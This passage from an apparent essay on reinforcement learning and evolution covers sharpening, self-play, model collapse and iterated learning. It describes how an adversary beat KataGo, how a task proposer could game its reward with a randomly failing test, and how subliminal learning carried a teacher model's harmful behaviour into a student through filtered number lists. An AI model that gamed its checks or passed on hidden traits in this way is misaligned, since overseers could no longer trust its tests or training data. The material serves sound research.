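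Some of this loss of variety is just learning, since a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers left. But a model can also lose variety among equally right answers. Suppose a model gives right answer A with probability 0.6, right answer B with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the ordinary gradient for such a case: each answer's logit changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average is 0.8, so A's logit rises by 0.12 and B's by only 0.04. A was three times as common as B before the step and is about 3.25 times as common after it, even though both earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would have stayed at three.

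The network's existing preference therefore pushes training in a direction that the reward rule does not specify. Like developmental bias, this preference affects which variants are available for selection, and it grows with every step. Chance also affects which variants are available, because an equally good method that happens not to appear in a group receives no reward that round.

*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) examined this at the level of whole methods. It sorted a model's attempts into a small set of strategies and found that ordinary sampling mostly used the dominant strategy for each problem, but plain-language instructions could reliably bring out the others. Reinforcement learning sometimes made these alternatives part of the model's normal behaviour and sometimes made them harder to bring out.

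With GRPO, a loss of variety in the answers eventually stops training. *STARE* (2026) notes that the answers in a group become so similar that the number of useful steps is limited, and that sampling more randomly only postpones this. This happens because answers that all earn the same reward all score zero. *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses a collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising, since low entropy alone is not a sign of trouble. It then goes back to an earlier copy of the model and continues with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied output.

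### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among things it could already do, then its abilities come from earlier training, and reinforcement learning changes how often it uses them. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this is the case, mostly using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. If reinforcement learning makes it always solve six of the problems and never solve the other four, both figures become 60%.

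Yue and colleagues reported something like this in 2025. According to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when allowed hundreds of attempts. This is called sharpening. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found it outside mathematics as well. The study tested 14 pairs of models, before and after the later stages of training, on three sets of tasks that involve using tools over many steps. In 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and task set, the later training reduced how much a model could gain from up to 128 attempts. In one simulated shopping task, the share of problems that a model always solved rose from 0 to 26%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44%. The companies that made these models have not fully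 disclosed their training methods, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

Yang split the improvement of 20 models into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong on all eight attempts. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the model trained by reinforcement learning had solved, by sampling again or reading the solutions, and confirmed the result for just 3.5% of them.

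*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a few tokens can reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the original model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, was enough to recover 35%. But simply imitating the trained model's habits could also lower performance, and forcing the word "Wait" at fixed places cut the success rate to 4.5%.

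The trained model had become much more uniform, with 3.2 different openings in 16 answers, compared with 15.6 for the original. At 256 attempts, it no longer had an advantage over the original. But a mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The same training had improved the model's choices and reduced its variety, but these effects were partly separable.

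Other experiments do find new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems on which a model at first failed every attempt. Training in stages, which initially gave credit for partial success, led to a sudden jump to mastery. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models could then handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they had not seen. *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, reports strong gains on familiar skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

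The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A method a model would use once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256, so pass@256 can't distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. Controlled studies help because the experimenters know what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained models on chess from scratch. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out good moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced bad moves.

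Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the available methods even more tightly. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random, and all three versions solved about 80% of easy puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models trained on both methods passed 95% because they learned which method suited which puzzle, but no model developed a method it had not been taught.

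The evidence suggests that sharpening is the normal result when a model has only its own attempts and a pass-or-fail checker. The two-answer calculation also leads us to expect this, since a method at π = 0.0001 gets almost no signal. The clearest exceptions involve outside help, such as credit for partial success. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation.

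Cai and colleagues supplied the missing variants directly. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. Each round began by retesting the current model, so its failures helped determine which problems it trained on next.

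## Self-play and self-made tasks

With a fixed checker, a correct answer to a problem stays correct even as the network's habits change. In self-play, however, the network trains against itself or its earlier versions, so whether a move is good depends on how the network itself now plays.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to model fights between animals of the same species. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A hawk always fights, and a dove backs off from a fight. Two doves get 1 each on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gets 2 and the injured hawk gets −4, so hawks average −1 when they fight each other.

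If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, and a dove averages 1 − p. The hawk's advantage is the difference:

(2 − 3p) − (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

At p = 0.1 the advantage is +0.8, because a hawk mostly meets doves. At p = 0.9 it is −0.8. Selection therefore moves the population towards half hawks and half doves from either side. This is frequency-dependent selection, and Svensson is right that standard theory already covers it.

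Suppose a single network plays hawk with probability p against a copy of itself. The policy-gradient signal on the logit is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is about +0.07 at p = 0.1 and −0.07 at p = 0.9. Training therefore encourages hawk at p = 0.1 and discourages it at p = 0.9, although the rules and the move are the same. Counting complete attempts as the variants no longer makes fitness constant, because although "play hawk against a dove" always earns 2, a player controls only its own half of that attempt.

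Training can also lower the network's average reward. In this game the average is 1 − 2p², so it falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.5. As in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the update doesn't account for the network's effect on its next opponent. If it did, it would follow the slope of the average reward, −4p, and training would lead to a network that always plays dove.

### Why self-play can go in circles

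Self-play settles down in Hawk-Dove, but it may not in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the network plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of itself, rock averages 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25, so training favours paper. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and once scissors is common, rock does.

Under the replicator equation, the three probabilities cycle forever without getting closer to one third each. When selection happens in discrete steps, the swings grow. Yet each new version beats the previous one on average, so someone who compared only successive versions would think the system was steadily improving.

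Keeping old opponents in training can stop the chase. If the network plays against a mixture of past versions that together chose the three moves equally often, no move has an advantage. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) proposes that long cultural memory similarly keeps people from repeatedly learning and unlearning the same things. This is a conjecture about human history, but networks do forget old opponents during training.

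### From checkers to hide-and-seek

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, played against a copy of itself. One copy adjusted how it scored positions while the other stayed fixed, and when the learner did better, the fixed copy took over its settings. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network, learned backgammon mostly by playing itself and came close to the level of the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random play, given only the rules of Go. It used its network to guide a search through possible continuations, then trained the network to predict the move the search chose and the winner of the game. It surpassed the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

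A beginner who always plays a grandmaster loses whatever moves it makes, so it learns little from the results. An opponent of equal strength is more useful, and in self-play the opponent improves at the learner's pace. The 2019 paper on cultural memory calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found six stages of this kind in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, and seekers for seeing them. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. The hiders then learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over. The hiders began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. The seekers next learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which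 a quirk of the simulated physics made possible. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes too.

The shelter resembles a beaver's dam, since it changes which actions work for everyone nearby. But each new game starts with loose boxes, so the shelter doesn't last. The hiders' tendency to build does last, because it is stored in their weights, and it is part of the seekers' environment. So in Lewontin's equations, the seekers' E includes the hiders' O.

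### How to beat KataGo

Winning against oneself is a narrow test, as the Go program KataGo shows. KataGo trained by self-play in the same general way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, entirely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Because that copy did not change, the adversary faced a fixed environment and could specialise in KataGo's weaknesses.

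The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of their games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, and it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

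The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary loses to most amateurs. These results form a cycle, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had expected such cycles to become rarer at high levels of skill.

Self-play probably missed the weakness because both players shared it. Ostrovski and colleagues found that a network playing for itself corrects moves it has overrated, but this works only if the opponent punishes the mistake. If neither copy of KataGo attacks a ring properly, neither loses games by misjudging it. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. A real run samples only a tiny fraction of possible games, so it has no such guarantee.

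Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, and the resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 8% as much computation as the defence had, that adversary won 92% of games. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search. Replacing KataGo's network with a different type did not remove the weakness either.

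Tseng and colleagues rule out the type of network and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. The argument is reasonable, but it works by elimination, and self-play explains how the blind spot arose better than it explains why the blind spot was so hard to remove. In their second repair, 18% of the defender's games were against an adversary that played quite unlike it, yet the defender still learned to resist particular rings without learning to protect rings in general.

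### Networks that write their own problems

Language models can use a less symmetrical kind of self-play, in which a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model does both. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver must work out the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples. The system runs each proposed program in Python to find the right answer, and rejects programs that crash or give different results on two runs. The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged.

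The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer's reward is 0.75. When the solver improves to seven out of eight, the reward for the same task falls to 0.125, and at eight out of eight it falls to zero. The reward for proposing the task, like the reward for playing hawk, falls as training succeeds.

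Zhao and colleagues trained coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, which gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points on tests of programming and mathematics. On tasks like those they had trained on, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the larger two were still improving after 200 training steps.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions for another copy, the Solver, and the Solver's most common answer is treated as correct. The Challenger is rewarded most when half of the Solver's answers agree with that majority. After three rounds, a model with 4 billion weights had gained 6.49 points in mathematics. But its average over all tests, according to the project page, rose from 27.10 to 34.27 in the first round, then only to 34.92 in the second, and fell to 34.64 in the third. Training on questions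 from an untrained Challenger was enough to raise the average to 30.83. With more rounds, models of every size got worse, and smaller ones declined sooner.

One reason is that a majority vote becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the accuracy of R-Zero's answers fell from 79% to 63%. Another problem, identified in *R-Diverse*, is that a penalty for repetition within one batch does not stop the Challenger from returning to old kinds of question in later rounds, so the questions can cycle while each batch looks varied.

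Liu and colleagues used outside documents instead of a program. Their Challenger generates a question and its answer from a document, and the Reasoner must answer without seeing the document. From a passage about the solar system, an early Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. From the same passage, a later one generated a question about how far an alien planet must be from its star for its moon to produce perfect eclipses. A model with 4 billion weights gained 9.1 points overall. In a separate comparison, training with the documents led to a score of 43.9%, compared with 40.7% without them.

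Freezing one role at a time showed that both had changed. A Reasoner frozen at step 200 answered 55% of that step's questions correctly, but only 35% of those from the final Challenger. When the Challenger was frozen instead, later Reasoners raised their success rate from 55% to 85%. An ordinary training curve can hide this progress, because harder questions lower the success rate while better answers raise it. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), for example, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply whenever the challenger supplied new questions.

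It is less clear how much the learner gains from writing the questions itself. Liu and colleagues also tried a larger, fixed model as Challenger. This produced 7.2 of the 9.1 points gained by the 4-billion-weight model, but only 2.6 of the 5.7 points gained by an 8-billion-weight model. A proposer that never adapts to the learner can therefore supply much of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed model was also stronger.

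### When the proposer wins and the solver stops learning

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied self-play to real software. One model breaks working code and weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, then switches roles and tries to repair the code. Running the tests on the real program provides the outside check. The model gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two sets of human-reported software problems, more than the same model gained from training on human-written issues.

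Two of their comparisons help show what the loop contributes. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the lack of an evolving supply of bugs. But that model also got no practice writing bugs, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In the second comparison, rewarding the proposer for any valid bug worked almost as well as also rewarding it for suitable difficulty. The proposer could apparently supply useful tasks with little reward for their effect on the solver.

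A proposer that becomes too good at earning that credit could stop the solver from learning. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player that stops improving risks losing. But a proposer does best when the solver succeeds at some ideal rate, which Wei and colleagues put at around 20% for their reward. If the proposer can write the tests, it could write one that fails at random four times out of five and keep earning a high reward while the solver learns nothing. A less powerful proposer could ask the solver to multiply longer and longer numbers and neglect everything else.

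Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed a decline of this kind in long runs. Their proposer wrote practice theorems related to 3,323 target theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified the solver's proofs. When the reward depended only on difficulty, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver proved more practice theorems than before, but this did not help it prove more targets.

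Bailey and colleagues added a Guide, a fixed copy of the starting model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-weight model solved in four attempts at each. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference given that the estimate varied by about 1.1%. Freezing the proposer avoided the convoluted theorems, but the solver soon mastered the theorems it proposed and ran short of useful practice. This version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did not beat either version in which the proposer kept learning.

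Two other projects from 2026 keep different parts of the process outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions for a search agent, and an external search system supplies the information. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has one model write and solve optimisation problems, and rewards it by checking the formulation and running the code. *J-Zero* (2026) instead adds a model as judge.

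An outside check may matter most when deciding which tasks enter the training set. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven combinations of rewards and filters on two kinds of programming task. Without the filter that admitted only tasks whose code ran properly, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards. Giving the proposer a reward based on real execution even sped up the collapse if the solver's reward came from its own answers. Both kinds of task involved predicting what code outputs, so the finding may not carry over to questions in ordinary language.

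A task can pass a validity check and still not be worth learning. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer when training on a task changes the solver's weights in the same direction as a change that would help on reference problems. For coding, the reference problems are a fixed outside set with known solutions. The proposer is rewarded for its influence on the solver, but by a standard that people chose.

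### What the loop changes

Whether a model's behaviour affects what training favours can depend on which role the model is playing, proposer or solver. In Zhao and colleagues' system, it does for the proposer, because a task's value depends on how well the solver does. For the solver, Python determines the right answer to each task, so the network mainly affects which tasks it gets. In R-Zero, which has no outside check, the solver's habits also help determine which answers count as right.

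KataGo's ring weakness arose partly because its self-play lacked some strategies. The adversary in effect supplied one, the ring attack. The attack worked extremely well, so KataGo's style can't have kept it out of self-play by making it a bad strategy. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the hiders changed which strategies worked. Seekers could always run straight at the hiders, but this stopped working once the hiders built shelters.

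How long such changes last depends on what the engineers store. Zhao and colleagues keep every valid task for possible reuse, even if the proposer got no reward for it. Huang and colleagues build a new set of questions each round, so an old Challenger continues to affect training mainly through what the Solver learned from it.

It is harder to establish whether the network adds a direction of its own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the rules already determine which strategies no opponent can exploit. Hawk-Dove is not such a game, but it also has a fixed end point. A network that starts anywhere between p = 0 and p = 1 moves towards one half, and its earlier play affects only the path it takes there. In a game as large as Go, training stops far short of any such point, so the network's history can matter more.

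Self-made tasks have no comparable endpoint. Lean would have accepted proofs of short theorems as well as long ones, so the checker does not explain the drift towards long chains of alternatives. The designers' reward for difficulty allowed the drift, and the proposer and solver together produced it. But no proposed theorem changes what Lean accepts as a proof, just as no game of Go changes how stones are captured. The proposer that writes its own randomly failing test does change the checker, because that test is part of it.

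## Training on the outputs of earlier models

When people post a language model's output online and engineers later collect it for a corpus, that text helps train models that did not exist when it appeared. Published text can last much longer than a hider's shelter in self-play, which disappears when the next game begins, or a set of self-written problems, which lasts only as long as the engineers keep it. A series of models, each trained partly on its predecessors' text, is the closest match in machine learning to ecological inheritance, in which later generations live in an environment that earlier ones altered.

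Most machine-written text has no effect on later corpora. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that such text changes a language only if people take it up and keep it, which excludes a chatbot's answer that someone reads once and closes. The paper proposes measuring a model's influence against the changes the language would have undergone anyway. It also points out that machine-written variation is correlated at its source, because one model can put the same turn of phrase into a million documents, whereas a million human writers have different habits.

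### A hundred numbers at a time

The simplest lineage of this kind needs no neural network and consists only of normal distributions, or bell curves. The first has mean 0 and variance 1, and each later one is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the one before it. The old numbers are discarded each time, so the 100 new numbers are the only information about the original distribution available for each fit.

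The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed numbers as probable as possible, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this variance is too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, that is 0.99. The expected variance after t generations is therefore

0.99^t

which is about 0.90 after 10 generations and 0.37 after 100.

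The mean also drifts, because each fit misses the previous mean by a random amount. If many lineages start from the same distribution, the variance among their means after t generations is 1 − 0.99^t, or about 0.63 after 100. The variance remaining within a lineage is 0.99^t on average, so the variance lost within lineages equals the variance gained between them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the same relation for lineages that keep their old samples.

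Population geneticists see this pattern, called drift, in small, isolated populations, which lose different gene variants by chance. The procedure involves no selection because nothing in it favours one number over another.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the average shrinkage. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still goes to zero with this correction. The expected variance stays at 1 only because a few lineages with very large variances pull up the average. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel out. For example, a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original. After 100 generations, a typical lineage has about 36% of its original variance with the corrected formula and about 13% with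 the maximum-likelihood one.

Words can disappear in the same way. The chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words is (1 − p)^M, which is about 37% for a one-in-a-million word in a batch of a million. A model trained on that batch can never bring the word back if it gives unseen words no probability. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that the simplest version of this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift.

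Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before drift collapses a normal distribution grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. A word's chance of survival depends on how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred 1,000 times has a better than 99.9% chance of surviving 100 generations, while one that occurred 10 times has a chance between 10% and 26%.

### Replacing the old data or keeping them

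Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' outputs pollute the training data of the next generation. At first a model loses rare cases, and later its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. They also tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model, by training it on Wikipedia articles, having it write a continuation for every passage, training the next generation on those continuations, and repeating the process. Later generations were worse at predicting the original articles. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

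Drift probably explains only part of these results. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so common phrasing had an advantage in every generation. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1/0.8 and rescales the results, which turns a 60–40 split between two phrases into about 62–38. If every generation learned its predecessor's split perfectly and sampled in the same way, the split would be 78–22 after five generations and 98–2 after ten. This calculation includes no sampling error and nobody judges the text, so the shift toward the more common phrase comes from the temperature that the engineers chose.

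Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that each generation's data replace all earlier data. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. Error on the original data rose with every generation when each model trained only on its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Because accumulating data also enlarges the training set, they tried replacing the data with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

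GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the models were protected by a fixed set of data that later models could not alter, regardless of who or what wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* reaches a similar conclusion about networks of models that learn from one another. In that analysis, a model trained only on another model's outputs does not collapse if its source is stable.

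Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for simple linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, generation i supplies only one part in i of the data, and its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. The same series applies to the normal distribution. If each generation adds 100 numbers to the pool and nobody throws any away, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacement.

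Keeping the old data limits the drift but doesn't undo it, because the lineage converges on a slightly wrong answer. The bound also doesn't rule out losses in more complicated models. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

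### Where the question stands

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two groups disagreed about a graph showing that an image generator's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, error rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

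Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on deleting all earlier data, which companies do not do. Two of the four researchers had a stake in this argument because they also worked on the paper that proposed accumulation. All four still take the loss of rare cases seriously, since a model's average error can stay low while it gets worse at those cases.

Some later work is more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without real data and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a threshold for the ratio of human to synthetic data, above which training remains stable. The remedy is less controversial, and the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard advice to keep real human data in the corpus.

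Turgeman and Tirer's result from November 2026 is more encouraging, at least for normal distributions. In their version, each new batch mixes fresh real samples with samples from the latest fit, nobody can tell which is which, and all the old data stay. The fit then converges on the true distribution if any fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share may even dwindle to nothing if it does so slowly enough. With batches of constant size, the condition is that the sum of

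(real share of batch t) / t

over all batches is infinite. A share that falls as 1/ln t meets this condition, and one that falls as 1/√t does not.

Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, the estimate improves more slowly. With 90% synthetic data, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone. Detecting machine-written text would therefore help, even though convergence doesn't depend on it.

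Developers can also build a good model without training it directly on human text. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on models trained entirely on synthetic text that other models had derived mostly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One with 600 million weights scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than versions trained with the same amount of computation on filtered web documents or Wikipedia. The project started with human articles and ran for only one generation, so it doesn't test what happens over a long lineage. It does provide evidence that variety can easily be lost. When the developers prompted a single large model for questions, it produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they randomly varied the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of person asking it.

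### Selection by whoever curates

People and programs usually filter machine-written text before passing it on. They publish some drafts and delete others, and companies that build corpora remove what they consider bad. This filtering is a form of selection, and the curators' preferences determine its direction. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers use style A and the rest use style B, and that each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on. Without a filter, the expected share of A in the next generation is still 1%. If curators keep A answers twice as often as B answers, the odds of A double every generation, and its share reaches about 56% after seven generations and 91% after ten.

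The earlier models still affect the outcome, because curators can only choose among the texts that exist. But on this simple account, a different model that also started with 1% A answers would have led to the same outcome.

Riis compares two kinds of filter, using models that predict each word from the few words before it. One kind admits text that is typical of the existing corpus. The corpus then loses any structure that extends further than the models' short memory, until looking further ahead no longer helps to predict it. The other kind selects for quality, correctness or novelty, and structure that a short-memory model cannot produce survives if the filter requires it. The theorems cover only these simple models, but Riis expects the same forces to act on modern networks.

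A filter can also remove useful material. In an illustration based on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter favoured continuations that would not soon lead to unfamiliar word combinations. With this filter, the model kept more of its memory for context, but its text became more repetitive. Riis adds that publishing only finished proofs or working programs may help later models imitate good results but deprive them of failed attempts that could teach them to search.

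Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested filters on language models with 7 billion weights over ten generations. One condition kept all the generated passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries. Only the third condition sustained compositionality, which is how reliably sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The random filter discarded just as much text without sustaining it, so the benefit came from the standard used to select passages. The larger model and the researchers' choice of tasks supplied that standard from outside the lineage.

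### When learners converge on their own bias

Drift has no preferred direction and a curator imposes one from outside, but the learners themselves can also supply a direction. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the clearest result of this kind in 2007, in a study of how languages change as one generation learns them from another. In this process, which they called iterated learning, each learner hears some examples, infers a language from them and produces the examples for the next learner.

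The learners in their model are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible language, and updates it on the examples it hears. Suppose there are two languages. Speakers of the first say "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise, and speakers of the second do the reverse. Every learner gives the first language a prior probability of 0.8, hears one word, and adopts a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

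A learner who hears "a" adopts the first language with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

and a learner who hears "b" adopts it with probability 0.31. If the chain begins with a speaker of the second language, the next learner has a 37% chance of adopting the first. That chance is 57% for the learner after that and 77% for the fifth, and it approaches 80%. If the chain begins with the first language, the chance falls towards 80% instead. In the long run, the probability of each language equals its prior probability, and the language of the first speaker makes no difference.

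Under repeated retraining, the proportions of the languages become stable, although individual lineages keep switching between them. Hearing more examples slows this process but doesn't change the final proportions. After hearing 100 words, a learner would almost never mistake the teacher's language for another, so the first speaker's language could last for a very large number of generations.

The result depends on how learners choose a language. If they always adopted the more probable one, in this example "a" would always lead to the first language and "b" to the second, and in the long run lineages would be split evenly between them. If the prior for the first language were 0.95, even "b" would lead to the first, and the second would disappear after one generation. So the bias always matters, but the chain reproduces the prior only when learners choose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

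A learner's prior, like developmental bias in teeth, makes some outcomes more likely before any selection. The prior has more influence here because each learner produces the next learner's evidence. If every learner had heard words from the original speaker, enough words would have overcome the prior. In a lineage, the prior acts again in every generation, while the original evidence fades.

Guo and colleagues report that people behave similarly. In one experiment, each participant learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the answers settled on straight lines that sloped upwards, whatever relation the first participant had seen.

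They designed their own experiment with language models to resemble such a chain. They trained every generation from the same base model, so that only the text passed from one to the next, and the base model's tendencies served as the prior. Without a filter, the compositionality score rose to 0.47 in the first three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second set of runs, which began with artificially regular texts, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The two sets of runs started from quite different texts but ended with similar scores, as they should if the learner's bias sets the direction. However, the researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, so some of the shared direction may have come from those settings.

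Convergence on a bias need not be harmful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a well-structured set of data instead of degrading. Its networks are far simpler than language models, so the prediction is limited evidence about how language models would behave.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

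The lineages described so far pass on what their text contains. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

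A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers on many topics after learning to write insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining lists still gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions.

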